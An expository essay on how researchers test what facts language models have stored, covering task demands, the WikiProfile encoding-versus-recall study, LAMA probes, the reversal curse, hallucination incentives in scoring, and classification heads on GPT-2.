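Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for the parts of a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. A child who knows the answer may still fail because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank (2024) say in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that something similar happens with language models. They compared more and less demanding versions of the same tests on 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

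Hu and Frank tested word prediction with LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. In the less demanding version, they measured the probability the model gave to the right word. In the more demanding version, they first asked "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?", so the model had to interpret a question as well as predict a word. In the grammar test, they either compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence or asked the model which was more grammatical. In two reasoning tests, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose from a fixed set.

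Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and this advantage tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of size on the advantage was statistically significant for three of the four tests, but not for a set of trick questions. Training had a similar effect in a model with 7 billion weights, which showed abilities earlier on the less demanding versions.

One of the trick questions shows why an easier format can also overstate a model's ability. A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50, although $3 is the tempting answer. On such questions, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred some other, stranger answer to both. The forced choice counts this as a success, and it isn't obvious that it should. Guessing between two options is also right half the time, whereas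 a written answer is rarely right by luck. Some of the gap between formats could therefore appear even in a model with no hidden ability.

Hu and Frank left out GPT-2 because it performed too poorly, and none of their four tests measures knowledge of facts about the world. But if the trend extends to models as small as GPT-2, its answers to direct questions are an especially poor guide to what it has stored.

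### Empty shelves and lost keys

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts that it stored but cannot recall (lost keys). Its test, WikiProfile, contains ten questions, written by an automated process, about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers collected more than 4 million answers from 13 models.

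One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. Calderon and colleagues check whether a model encodes this fact by giving it the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and having it either continue the text or answer a question placed after it. They check whether the model knows the fact by asking it four questions without the text. Paterson is the answer to two of them, and the band is the answer to the other two. Each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one in everyday language.

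A model answers each question eight times. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c + i}$$

and the model passes if the grade is above 0.5. A fact *f* counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions with context, *E*, and as known if it passes all four without context, *Q*:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

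Each model answers the four questions with and without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate text before the answer. It answers the encoding questions only without thinking, so that it cannot reason its way to a fact it hasn't stored. Each fact then gets one of five profiles. A model that has encoded the fact may recall it directly, recall it only with thinking, or not recall it at all. A model that has not encoded the fact usually fails the four questions too, but occasionally passes them with thinking.

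The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Here are the results for GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemma 3, a family of smaller Google models with 1 to 27 billion weights. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Encoded share of facts not recalled without thinking |
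|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 93% |

When Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall one of these facts without thinking, there is a 93% chance that it has encoded the fact anyway. For the smallest Gemma, the chance is only 14%. The two models encode 98% and 14% of all the facts, so a failure barely changes the chance that a fact is encoded, and knowing which model failed is much more informative.

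GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, is closest in size to the smallest Gemma, and OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text, so it probably encodes few of these facts. The idea that a model usually has the fact stored even when it answers wrongly therefore fits the strongest models of 2025 much better than GPT-2.

In the Gemma results, larger models were much better at recalling the facts they had encoded. The share of these facts recalled without thinking rose from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily recall better. The share of all facts that were encoded but not recalled without thinking did grow with size, reaching 40%, but this happened because larger models encoded more facts and recall didn't keep up.

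Part of the gap between encoding and recall also comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four other questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though no question was harder than any other. The real questions are far from independent, so the gap due to the definitions must be smaller than this. On the two questions that run in the same direction as Wikipedia's text, GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of the facts it encodes, compared with about 65% on all four, which still leaves a substantial shortfall of 17%.

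Calderon and colleagues found that recall was worse for obscure facts when they compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. For strong models, failure to store rare facts seems to explain only a small part of this difference, although earlier researchers had often assumed it was why models get those facts wrong.

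In 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and questions in everyday language, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates after correcting for the number of tests. BERT's accuracy on one relation had more than doubled when the template changed, but the two studies varied different things. BERT had to infer from an incomplete sentence what belonged in the gap, while every WikiProfile question states what is being asked for, and the researchers discarded ambiguous questions. They also compared overall success rates, which would stay the same if rewording turned fifty right answers wrong and fifty wrong answers right.

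### How thinking helps recall

Thinking appears to help language models recall facts, somewhat as going over related memories may help a person find a name on the tip of their tongue. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly. It helped most where recall was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

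This is surprising because the questions need no chain of reasoning. For example, a model either has or lacks the fact that the English band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might just make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, such as Oasis coming from Manchester and the Boardwalk hosting new bands there. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

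More variety would produce occasional right answers but not consistent ones. Models trained to think became more consistently correct, so variety cannot be the main reason they improved. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time. Asking GPT-2 to think would probably help even less.

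It is harder to rule out that the model infers the answer instead of recalling it. Thinking corrected the answers for at most 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, a far smaller share than for encoded facts, and Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign of retrieval. But they acknowledge that a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could infer the answer. They still prefer retrieval as the simpler explanation for such direct questions. They also cite *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the benefit of thinking both to the extra computation the model gets before it answers and to the related facts it may write down, which prime the right answer.

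### Does the context test storage or help guessing?

These conclusions assume that a model must have stored a fact if it can fill that fact into a Wikipedia passage. The passages are long, with a median of 100 words. They could help the model retrieve a fact it has stored, or they could contain enough clues for it to infer the answer from other things it has learned.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. In their instructions, they reject "South Africa" as the missing end of a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg, because anyone could fill it in without having heard of the airline. Yet they rate "tennis player" as an excellent choice after "Liam Tarquin Broady is a British professional", even though there are few enough professional sports that a model with no knowledge of Broady might well guess tennis. A bassist's name is much harder to guess, so the risk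 of a correct guess varies from fact to fact.

Two results suggest that guessing from clues in the passages does not fully explain the models' correct answers. The smallest Gemma was given the same passages but met the pass mark for only 14.3% of the facts, so the clues cannot be very obvious. The strongest models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 0.5 to 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to be right. A model choosing among several plausible names would usually get at least one of eight answers wrong.

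Neither result settles the matter, because a stronger model is also a better guesser and might make the same good guess every time. Calderon and colleagues report no control using passages about things the models cannot have read about, such as invented people or events after their training ended. If Gemini 3 Pro completed 30% of these passages correctly, its 98% would overstate what it had stored.

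A test can also miss facts that a model knows. Gwern's maxim is that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, and this applies to a failure to complete a passage as much as to any other wrong answer. Some of the facts that appear to be missing from the smallest Gemma may be there, and a better test might find them.

### What would count as evidence of absence

If every failure is the fault of the prompt, no result could show that a model lacks a fact. Claims of hidden knowledge also become too easy to confirm, because with no limits on the prompt, one can get GPT-2 to write almost anything, including that Lyon is the capital of France. For a claim about hidden knowledge to be useful, researchers have to specify in advance which prompts are allowed and what would count as success.

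Under those conditions, failures can count as evidence, and how much they count depends on how good the test is at finding stored facts. Let π be the probability that a model has stored a fact before anyone tests it, and let *s* be the share of stored facts that the test recovers. Ignoring lucky guesses, the probability that the model has stored the fact despite failing is

$$P(\text{stored} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{\pi(1 - s)}{\pi(1 - s) + (1 - \pi)}$$

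Suppose a fact has a 50% chance of being stored in the model. If the model fails a test that recovers 20% of stored facts, the chance that the fact is there drops only to 44%, but if the test recovers 90%, it drops to 9%. To estimate this recovery rate, *s*, researchers can try the test on similar facts that the model has already produced in another way. If a prompt with three examples gets GPT-2 to name nearly every capital that it can produce under any wording, but not Bhutan's, that failure is good evidence that it never learned Bhutan's capital. Failures on several different tests are stronger evidence, provided the tests don't all fail for the same reason.

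Low probabilities can also be informative. Suppose GPT-2 never names Accra after a certain prompt, but gives it a higher probability when the prompt mentions Ghana than when it mentions Peru or Norway. The weights must then contain some link between Ghana and Accra. If mentioning Ghana doesn't make Accra more probable in any of several reasonable prompts, the evidence for a stored fact is weak. The fact could still be there, because it is sometimes possible to identify an answer from a model's hidden states even when it never appears in 1,000 samples.

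The training text can sometimes show that a fact is missing without any prompt, because a model cannot have stored a fact that its training text neither stated nor implied. Researchers can check the training text of Pythia and OLMo, two of the model families that Hu and Frank tested, because it is public. The links in WebText, GPT-2's training data, stop in December 2017, so it almost certainly doesn't include France's win at the 2018 World Cup. If a test indicates that GPT-2 has stored this fact, the test is measuring something other than stored knowledge.

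## Does a right answer show that the fact is known?

A model can give the right answer about a fact it has never stored. On LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test, giving the same answer to every question about a relation scores 22.0% and requires no knowledge of the people or places in the questions. Models can also be right for less obvious reasons, and researchers have designed tests to detect several of them.

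### Guessing from names

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that the smaller version of BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. But it could have guessed this from his first name, because Jean is a French name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it answered Italian. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who both spoke French.

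To see how much such guesses contribute to LAMA scores, Poerner and colleagues deleted the questions that could be guessed from the names in them and called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". The first filter removed every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. These were 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For people's names, they asked BERT to complete sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If French was among BERT's top three answers for either "Jean" or "Marais", they deleted the question about Jean Marais's native language. This second filter removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language.

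The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. The larger BERT's fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

Most of BERT's drop probably came from losing the help of the names, rather than from the deleted questions being easier for another reason, such as being about more famous people. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia in place of each name, so it had no access to the name's spelling. Deleting the questions barely changed its score, which went from 29.1% to 28.2%. BERT may still have known some of the deleted facts, since a model can store an answer even when the name also reveals it.

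Adding facts to a model doesn't remove the problem. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists results for several models given extra facts. They all scored 6 to 9 percentage points lower on LAMA's Wikidata questions after questions with revealing names were removed. GPT-2 XL's 22.8% on the Wikidata questions comes from the unfiltered test, so some of its right answers may also be guesses based on names. The capital of France is a better test question here, because nothing in the name "France" suggests "Paris".

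### Ignoring "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's questions. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave "fly" a higher probability after "cannot". Its top answer was the same with and without "not" for 45% of the facts in Wikidata relations where many subjects share an object. For one version of ELMo, an older language model, the figure was 89%.

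A model that has only learned that "fly" often appears near "birds" would behave this way. It would complete "Birds can" correctly without having stored anything about what birds can do. Kassner and Schütze also compared how the models ranked all candidate words, and found that adding "not" generally changed the ranking less than changing the subject did, for example from Einstein to Newton.

However, the test is somewhat unfair to a program that predicts text. People rarely write about where somebody was not born, and no particular city is the right ending for "Anatoly Alexine was not born in the city of". BERT put Moscow there, his actual birthplace. It could have stored that fact and still had no better word to predict. After "The capital of X is not", the top predictions were sensible words such as "known" and "listed".

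The scarcity of negative sentences in ordinary text can't be the whole explanation, though. Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT on artificial sentences about 200 invented subjects, and half of the sentences were negative. If a subject was good, for example, it was also not bad. BERT memorised about 90% of the sentences it saw, but completed only about 20% of the unseen ones correctly, whether positive or negative. Further training on sentences labelled true or false raised its accuracy on unseen sentences to 100%, so BERT could learn negation but hadn't learned it from prediction alone.

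### One misleading word

Kassner and Schütze also put a wrong word in front of questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly. "Talk? Birds can ___" made it answer "talk". The damage depended on the word. These are the results for Wikidata relations where many subjects share an object:

| Word placed before "Munich is located in ___" | How they chose it | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
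| "Dinosaurs?" | At random | 22% |
| "Somalia?" | The answer to another question about the same relation | 48% |
| "Prussia?" | A wrong answer that BERT itself had ranked highly | 60% |
| "Prussia?", then 20 neutral sentences | As above | 41% |

When the inserted word was one BERT had ranked highly, BERT got wrong almost all the birthplaces it had previously got right, but only 30% of the one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. GPT-2 XL also did far better than stock answers on one-to-one relations. Both results suggest that models store these facts more reliably than most others.

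A word that has just appeared in a text often appears again, so it is reasonable for a text predictor to favour it. BERT may therefore still have had information about Munich when it lost the right answer, but its preference for that answer was weak enough for one word to overturn.

### The same question in other words

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) collected 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. A model should complete "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___" with the same answer, the television channel Showtime. Consistency is the share of pairs of templates for which the model's two answers match. If the model answers Showtime for eight of nine templates and NBC for the ninth, 28 of the 36 pairs match, so the consistency is 78%.

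They made the task easier by letting the models choose only among the possible answers for each relation. The larger BERT still often changed its answer:

| Measure | Larger BERT | One stock answer per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Right under at least one template | 65.7% | 23.2% |
| Right under LAMA's original template | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Right under every template | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Pairs of templates that get the same answer | 61.1% | 100% |

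BERT counts as knowing two-thirds of these facts or fewer than a third, depending on how strict the measure is about wording. On the strict measure, it scores only about six percentage points above the stock answers, and several other models scored below them.

Consistency and knowledge tend to go together. BERT gave the same answer to both templates in a pair 65% of the time for facts it got right at least once, and 48% of the time for facts it never got right. But consistency alone isn't evidence of knowledge, since a model that repeats a stock answer is also consistent.

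### Facts that run one way

"Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" and "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" state the same fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on one of these sentences may be unable to complete the other.

"The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 on invented facts that the model could not have read elsewhere, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, which always put the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

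| Order in the training sentences | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

After GPT-3 was trained on sentences that gave a name and then a description, prompting it with the description didn't even make the right name more probable than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Yet models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so they can treat the two orders as equivalent.

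Berglund and colleagues suggest that models don't learn both directions because each training update only improves predictions for the text in the order it was written. A sentence with Tereshkova's name first adjusts the weights so that her name makes "the first woman in space" more likely, but this need not make her name more likely after the description. Changing the training method helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Meta's Llama, trained like GPT-2 to predict the next token, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved reverse answers by also training on text with the word order reversed, except within names.

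The effect seems to exist for real people too. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text mentioned each fact in each order.

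Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap with their facts from Wikipedia. When GPT-5 answered without thinking first, it recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded if the question followed Wikipedia's order, and 74% if the question reversed it. When they made the questions multiple choice, with three plausible wrong answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine of them. If a model had no link between the Boardwalk club in Manchester and the band that first played there, seeing the name Oasis in a list shouldn't help it much. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link but often fail to recall the answer when the question reverses the order in which they learned the fact. Thinking before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from nine percentage points to two, which also fits this explanation.

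However, the multiple-choice result does not require a link in both directions. When Oasis is among the options, the model could use the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Thinking could help in the same way if the model lists some Manchester bands and checks each one. On either account, the model contains the fact but fails to recall it, and it may have no direct link from the club to the band.

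The two studies also tested different kinds of fact. Berglund and colleagues made sure that each invented fact appeared in only one order, while GPT-5's training text probably contains many of the Wikipedia facts in both. GPT-2's training text surely contains the capital of France in both orders too. If a fact appeared only once or twice in GPT-2's training text, a right answer in one direction gives little reason to expect a right answer in the other.

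### Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

A right answer would be better evidence if models gave no answer when they lacked the fact. LAMA doesn't allow this, because the model has to rank some word first. Chatbots can output "I don't know", but the usual way of marking their answers discourages it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

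Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365, is better than nothing. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing is worthwhile only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

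With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine it is 90%.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, the model scores 52 on average by guessing and 40 by abstaining. This ordinary marking favours guessing, although on average 12 of the 52 right answers are luck. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores only 4 on average, while abstaining still scores 40.

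Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarises the work, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
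| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than the newer model, but only about a quarter of the answers it gives are right, compared with nearly half of the newer model's.

Rewarding abstention changes what a model does. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports training the model Qwen3-8B with a reward that scored "I don't know" as highly as a right answer. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in the PopQA test, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It still answered nearly half the questions, although it could have earned the full reward by never answering.

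These incentives can't explain GPT-2's guesses, because OpenAI trained it only to predict text. Its prompt for Natural Questions was a list of questions and answers, and such lists seldom contain "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that prediction alone leads to false answers even when the training text contains no errors. A model learns that a date follows "was born on" long before it learns everyone's birthday, so it produces a plausible date. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that a well-calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text.

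### People guess too

One could reply that people do all of this too, and we still say they know things. Students bluff in exams. Most of us would guess that someone called Jean speaks French. We recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and we find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a single contradiction or lucky guess proves a model knows nothing. It is a weaker defence of particular right answers, because we don't count a student's lucky guess as knowledge either, and a teacher who suspects one asks another question. The comparison with people also has limits, since Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's near-zero score on reversed facts. Kassner and Schütze say people would ignore a word like "Talk?" before a question about birds, which seems likely, although they didn't test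 any people.

### Checks that make a right answer count

How much a right answer proves depends on how easily a model could have given it without having the fact. Let π be the probability, before anyone asks, that the model has the fact, and let *g* be the chance that it would answer correctly without it. If a model that has the fact always answers correctly, then

$$P(\text{has the fact} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,g}$$

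Suppose π is 20%. A birthday is so hard to guess that a right answer raises the probability that the model knows it to about 99%. For Jean Marais's native language, an experimenter could estimate *g* by asking the model for the native language of invented people called Jean. If it answers French for 90% of them, its right answer about Marais raises the probability only to 22%.

A further question helps only if whatever produced the lucky answer would fail on it. Paraphrases can catch a model that has memorised one phrase, but a model that bases its answer on names will output "French" however the question is worded. One could test whether GPT-2 merely associates France with Paris by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "Paris is the capital of France" than to "Paris is not the capital of France", and whether it also completes "The largest port in France is" with "Paris". Reversing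 the question tests whether the model can also get from Paris to France. A model that fails this test may still have the fact in the direction it learned.

Calderon and colleagues found that rewording made no significant difference to newer models' success rates, but many individual answers are still unstable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. They had each model answer each question twice, and counted the answer only if the model judged its two attempts consistent. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

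| Model | Right, asked once | Wrong, asked once | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 was right on 53% of the questions it attempted when it answered once, and on 75% after the check. A quarter of its consistent answers were still wrong, so repeating an answer does not guarantee that it is true. The models were also poor at judging when not to answer. All four scored below zero without the check when they were told that a wrong answer would lose them the equivalent of three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

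*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 995 questions that Qwen3, a model with 30 billion weights, answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One was which Brazilian became vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When the model was first given misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a different mathematician, its accuracy on the 995 questions fell to 33.8%.

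For a larger set of facts, they wrote about eight questions each on closely related facts, such as other parts of Viana's career. They scored each fact by multiplying how often the model got the main question right by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones:

$$S = \hat{p}_{\text{main}} \times \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\Bigr)^{1/m}$$

A model that always gets the main question right, but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, scores 0.6. Xu and colleagues then took only the facts that the models had always answered correctly and showed the models misleading messages from other agents. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. For a version trained to think, the falls were 11.3 and 22.6 points, respectively.

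Right answers backed by related knowledge were therefore harder, but far from impossible, to dislodge. Giving in to a group also doesn't show that the fact is unknown. The test is modelled on the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people agreed with a group's wrong answers about the lengths of lines they could plainly see.

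## What can a task head reveal that generated text does not?

Every test so far has relied on which tokens a model favours, and that depends on the prompt's wording. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training a task head to sort texts into labels such as "true" and "false". Even if GPT-2 doesn't name Paris when asked for the capital of France, a head could learn to separate true statements about capitals from false ones. If the head also correctly sorts statements about countries missing from its training examples, GPT-2's hidden states must contain information that correlates with truth.

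### How a task head works

In GPT-2 XL, the final hidden state *h* has 1,600 numbers. The language model head's table has a row of the same length for each of the 50,257 tokens, so it holds about 80 million numbers. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page, the model also uses this table to look up incoming tokens, so replacing the head leaves the table in the trunk.

A task head does the same kind of calculation with far fewer rows:

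$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here *W* has a row of 1,600 numbers for each label, and *b* has one number per label. A head with two labels therefore has 1,600 × 2 + 2 = 3,202 numbers, about 25,000 times fewer than the language model head. It needs only one hidden state per text. vLLM, a program for running language models, uses the hidden state at the last token. Only that one can reflect the whole text, because each hidden state in GPT-2 depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

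The head starts with random numbers and learns from labelled examples. The penalty works as in GPT-2's original training, with labels in place of tokens. If the trunk stays fixed, each example changes the row *w*ₖ for label *k* by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(y_k - \hat{p}_k)\,h$$

where *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other, and η is a small step size. Suppose the head gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for "Paris is the capital of France". The row for "true" then moves a little towards that statement's hidden state, and the row for "false" moves equally far away from it. After many examples, only what the true statements have in common, and the false ones lack, keeps pushing the rows in the same direction.

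With two labels, only the difference between the rows matters. Writing *d* for that difference and *c* for the difference between the two numbers in *b*, we get

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(d \cdot h + c))}$$

The head computes one weighted sum of the 1,600 numbers and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. That is too simple to work out which city is a capital, so the trunk must have computed most of the answer. But 1,600 weights are enough to fit almost any labelling of 1,600 statements, even a random one, so only the head's accuracy on new statements is evidence that the trunk did so.

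The language model head's table almost certainly loses no information when it turns *h* into token scores, so any weighted sum of the numbers in *h* is also a weighted sum of the 50,257 scores. But generated text shows only which token the decoding rule picked. The most probable next token might be a full stop after both a true and a false statement, even though thousands of other scores differ slightly. A task head can add up these small differences because the labelled examples show which of them matter.

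Hugging Face offers a GPT-2 with both a language model head and a multiple-choice head. Another version marks where an answer begins and ends in a document the user supplies, so it can't test recall, only reading.

### What training may change

A new head on a frozen trunk is the most cautious set-up, because everything the head uses was already in the final hidden state. Researchers often let training change more than this, which usually raises the score but makes it harder to say where the answers came from. Here are four common set-ups, with figures for GPT-2 XL:

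| Set-up | What training changes | What success on new examples shows |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen trunk, new head | 3,202 numbers, for two labels | The final hidden state already separates the labels |
| Bias terms and new head | About 850,000 numbers | Small adjustments to existing computations can separate them |
| Full fine-tuning | All 1.5 billion weights | The model can learn the task from where it started |
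| Learned prompt | A few input vectors of 1,600 numbers each, and no weights | Some input can bring out the right answers from the unchanged weights |

A bias term is a constant that a layer adds to a sum after multiplying its inputs by weights. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, trained only the bias terms and a new head, leaving more than 99.9% of the original weights as they were. They compared this with other set-ups on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head*, made a similar comparison on a different mix of nine tasks, using RoBERTa, a later model of BERT's type. These are the average scores out of 100:

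| What training changed | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 62.1 | 65.8 |
| Bias terms and head | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| All weights | 82.3 | 87.0 |

Training only the head gave poor results. One GLUE task is to classify whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A head trained on a frozen BERT-base got 42.4% right, when guessing would get about a third. When the model's bias terms were trained too, accuracy rose to 81.4%. With only the first result, we would have badly underestimated the model.

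A more complicated head doesn't seem to solve this problem, since the one Yang and colleagues used already had an extra layer of 2,048 numbers. They suggest that the final hidden states are specialised for predicting missing words and may lack information that a classifier needs. Neither study tested GPT-2, but its final hidden states probably have a similar problem because they are used to predict the next token. The information may be easier to find in earlier layers, where researchers look for it with probes.

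Ben-Zaken and colleagues think the bias-term results support the view that fine-tuning exposes what a model had already learned rather than teaching it something new. It does seem unlikely that adjusting 0.09% of BERT's weights on a few thousand examples could teach it to understand English sentences.

Still, 0.09% of BERT-base is about 100,000 numbers, enough for quite a lot of new learning. Training an equally large random selection of weights instead gave an average of 78.5, which means much of the benefit did not depend on using the bias terms. On the largest datasets, full fine-tuning also did better than training only the bias terms. With 364,000 question pairs, it scored 87.1 against 84.0. The model presumably learned something from the extra examples that small adjustments could not bring out.

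The argument is stronger when training changes very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could achieve up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Ten weights, at the usual 16 bits each, can hold at most 160 bits. Choosing one answer from LAMA's 21,000 candidate words takes about 14 bits, so ten weights could store the answers to at most 11 LAMA questions. If such a small change made a model answer hundreds more questions correctly, most of those answers would have to come from what the model had already stored.

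Full fine-tuning gives the weakest evidence of what a model knew before training on the task, because the training examples can supply answers as well as show what the task is. A learned prompt leaves the weights unchanged but alters the hidden states, as a different wording would. On one task, Yang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning moved RoBERTa's final hidden states 42.5 units, while a method related to learned prompts, which feeds trained vectors into the layers, moved them 20.

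### Food at the end of the maze

An experimenter testing whether a mouse can learn a maze puts food at the end. The blogger nost argues that prompting a language model is like testing the mouse without food, since GPT-2 was trained to predict text, not to give right answers. Training on labelled examples gives the model a direct signal about what the experimenter wants, in the same form as its original training. The blogger calls this "ecological evaluation" and expects it to reveal an ability if the model has it.

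A prompted model has to infer the task as well as perform it. Larger models are better at inferring the task, which may explain some of their advantage over smaller ones, though readers usually credit all of it to the ability being tested.

People often respond by trying many prompts, but they use their own knowledge of language to diagnose what went wrong, so the result partly reflects what they know. They may also spend much more time on the newest model than on GPT-2. Training a task head replaces this search with an automatic procedure that an experimenter can apply to every model in the same way.

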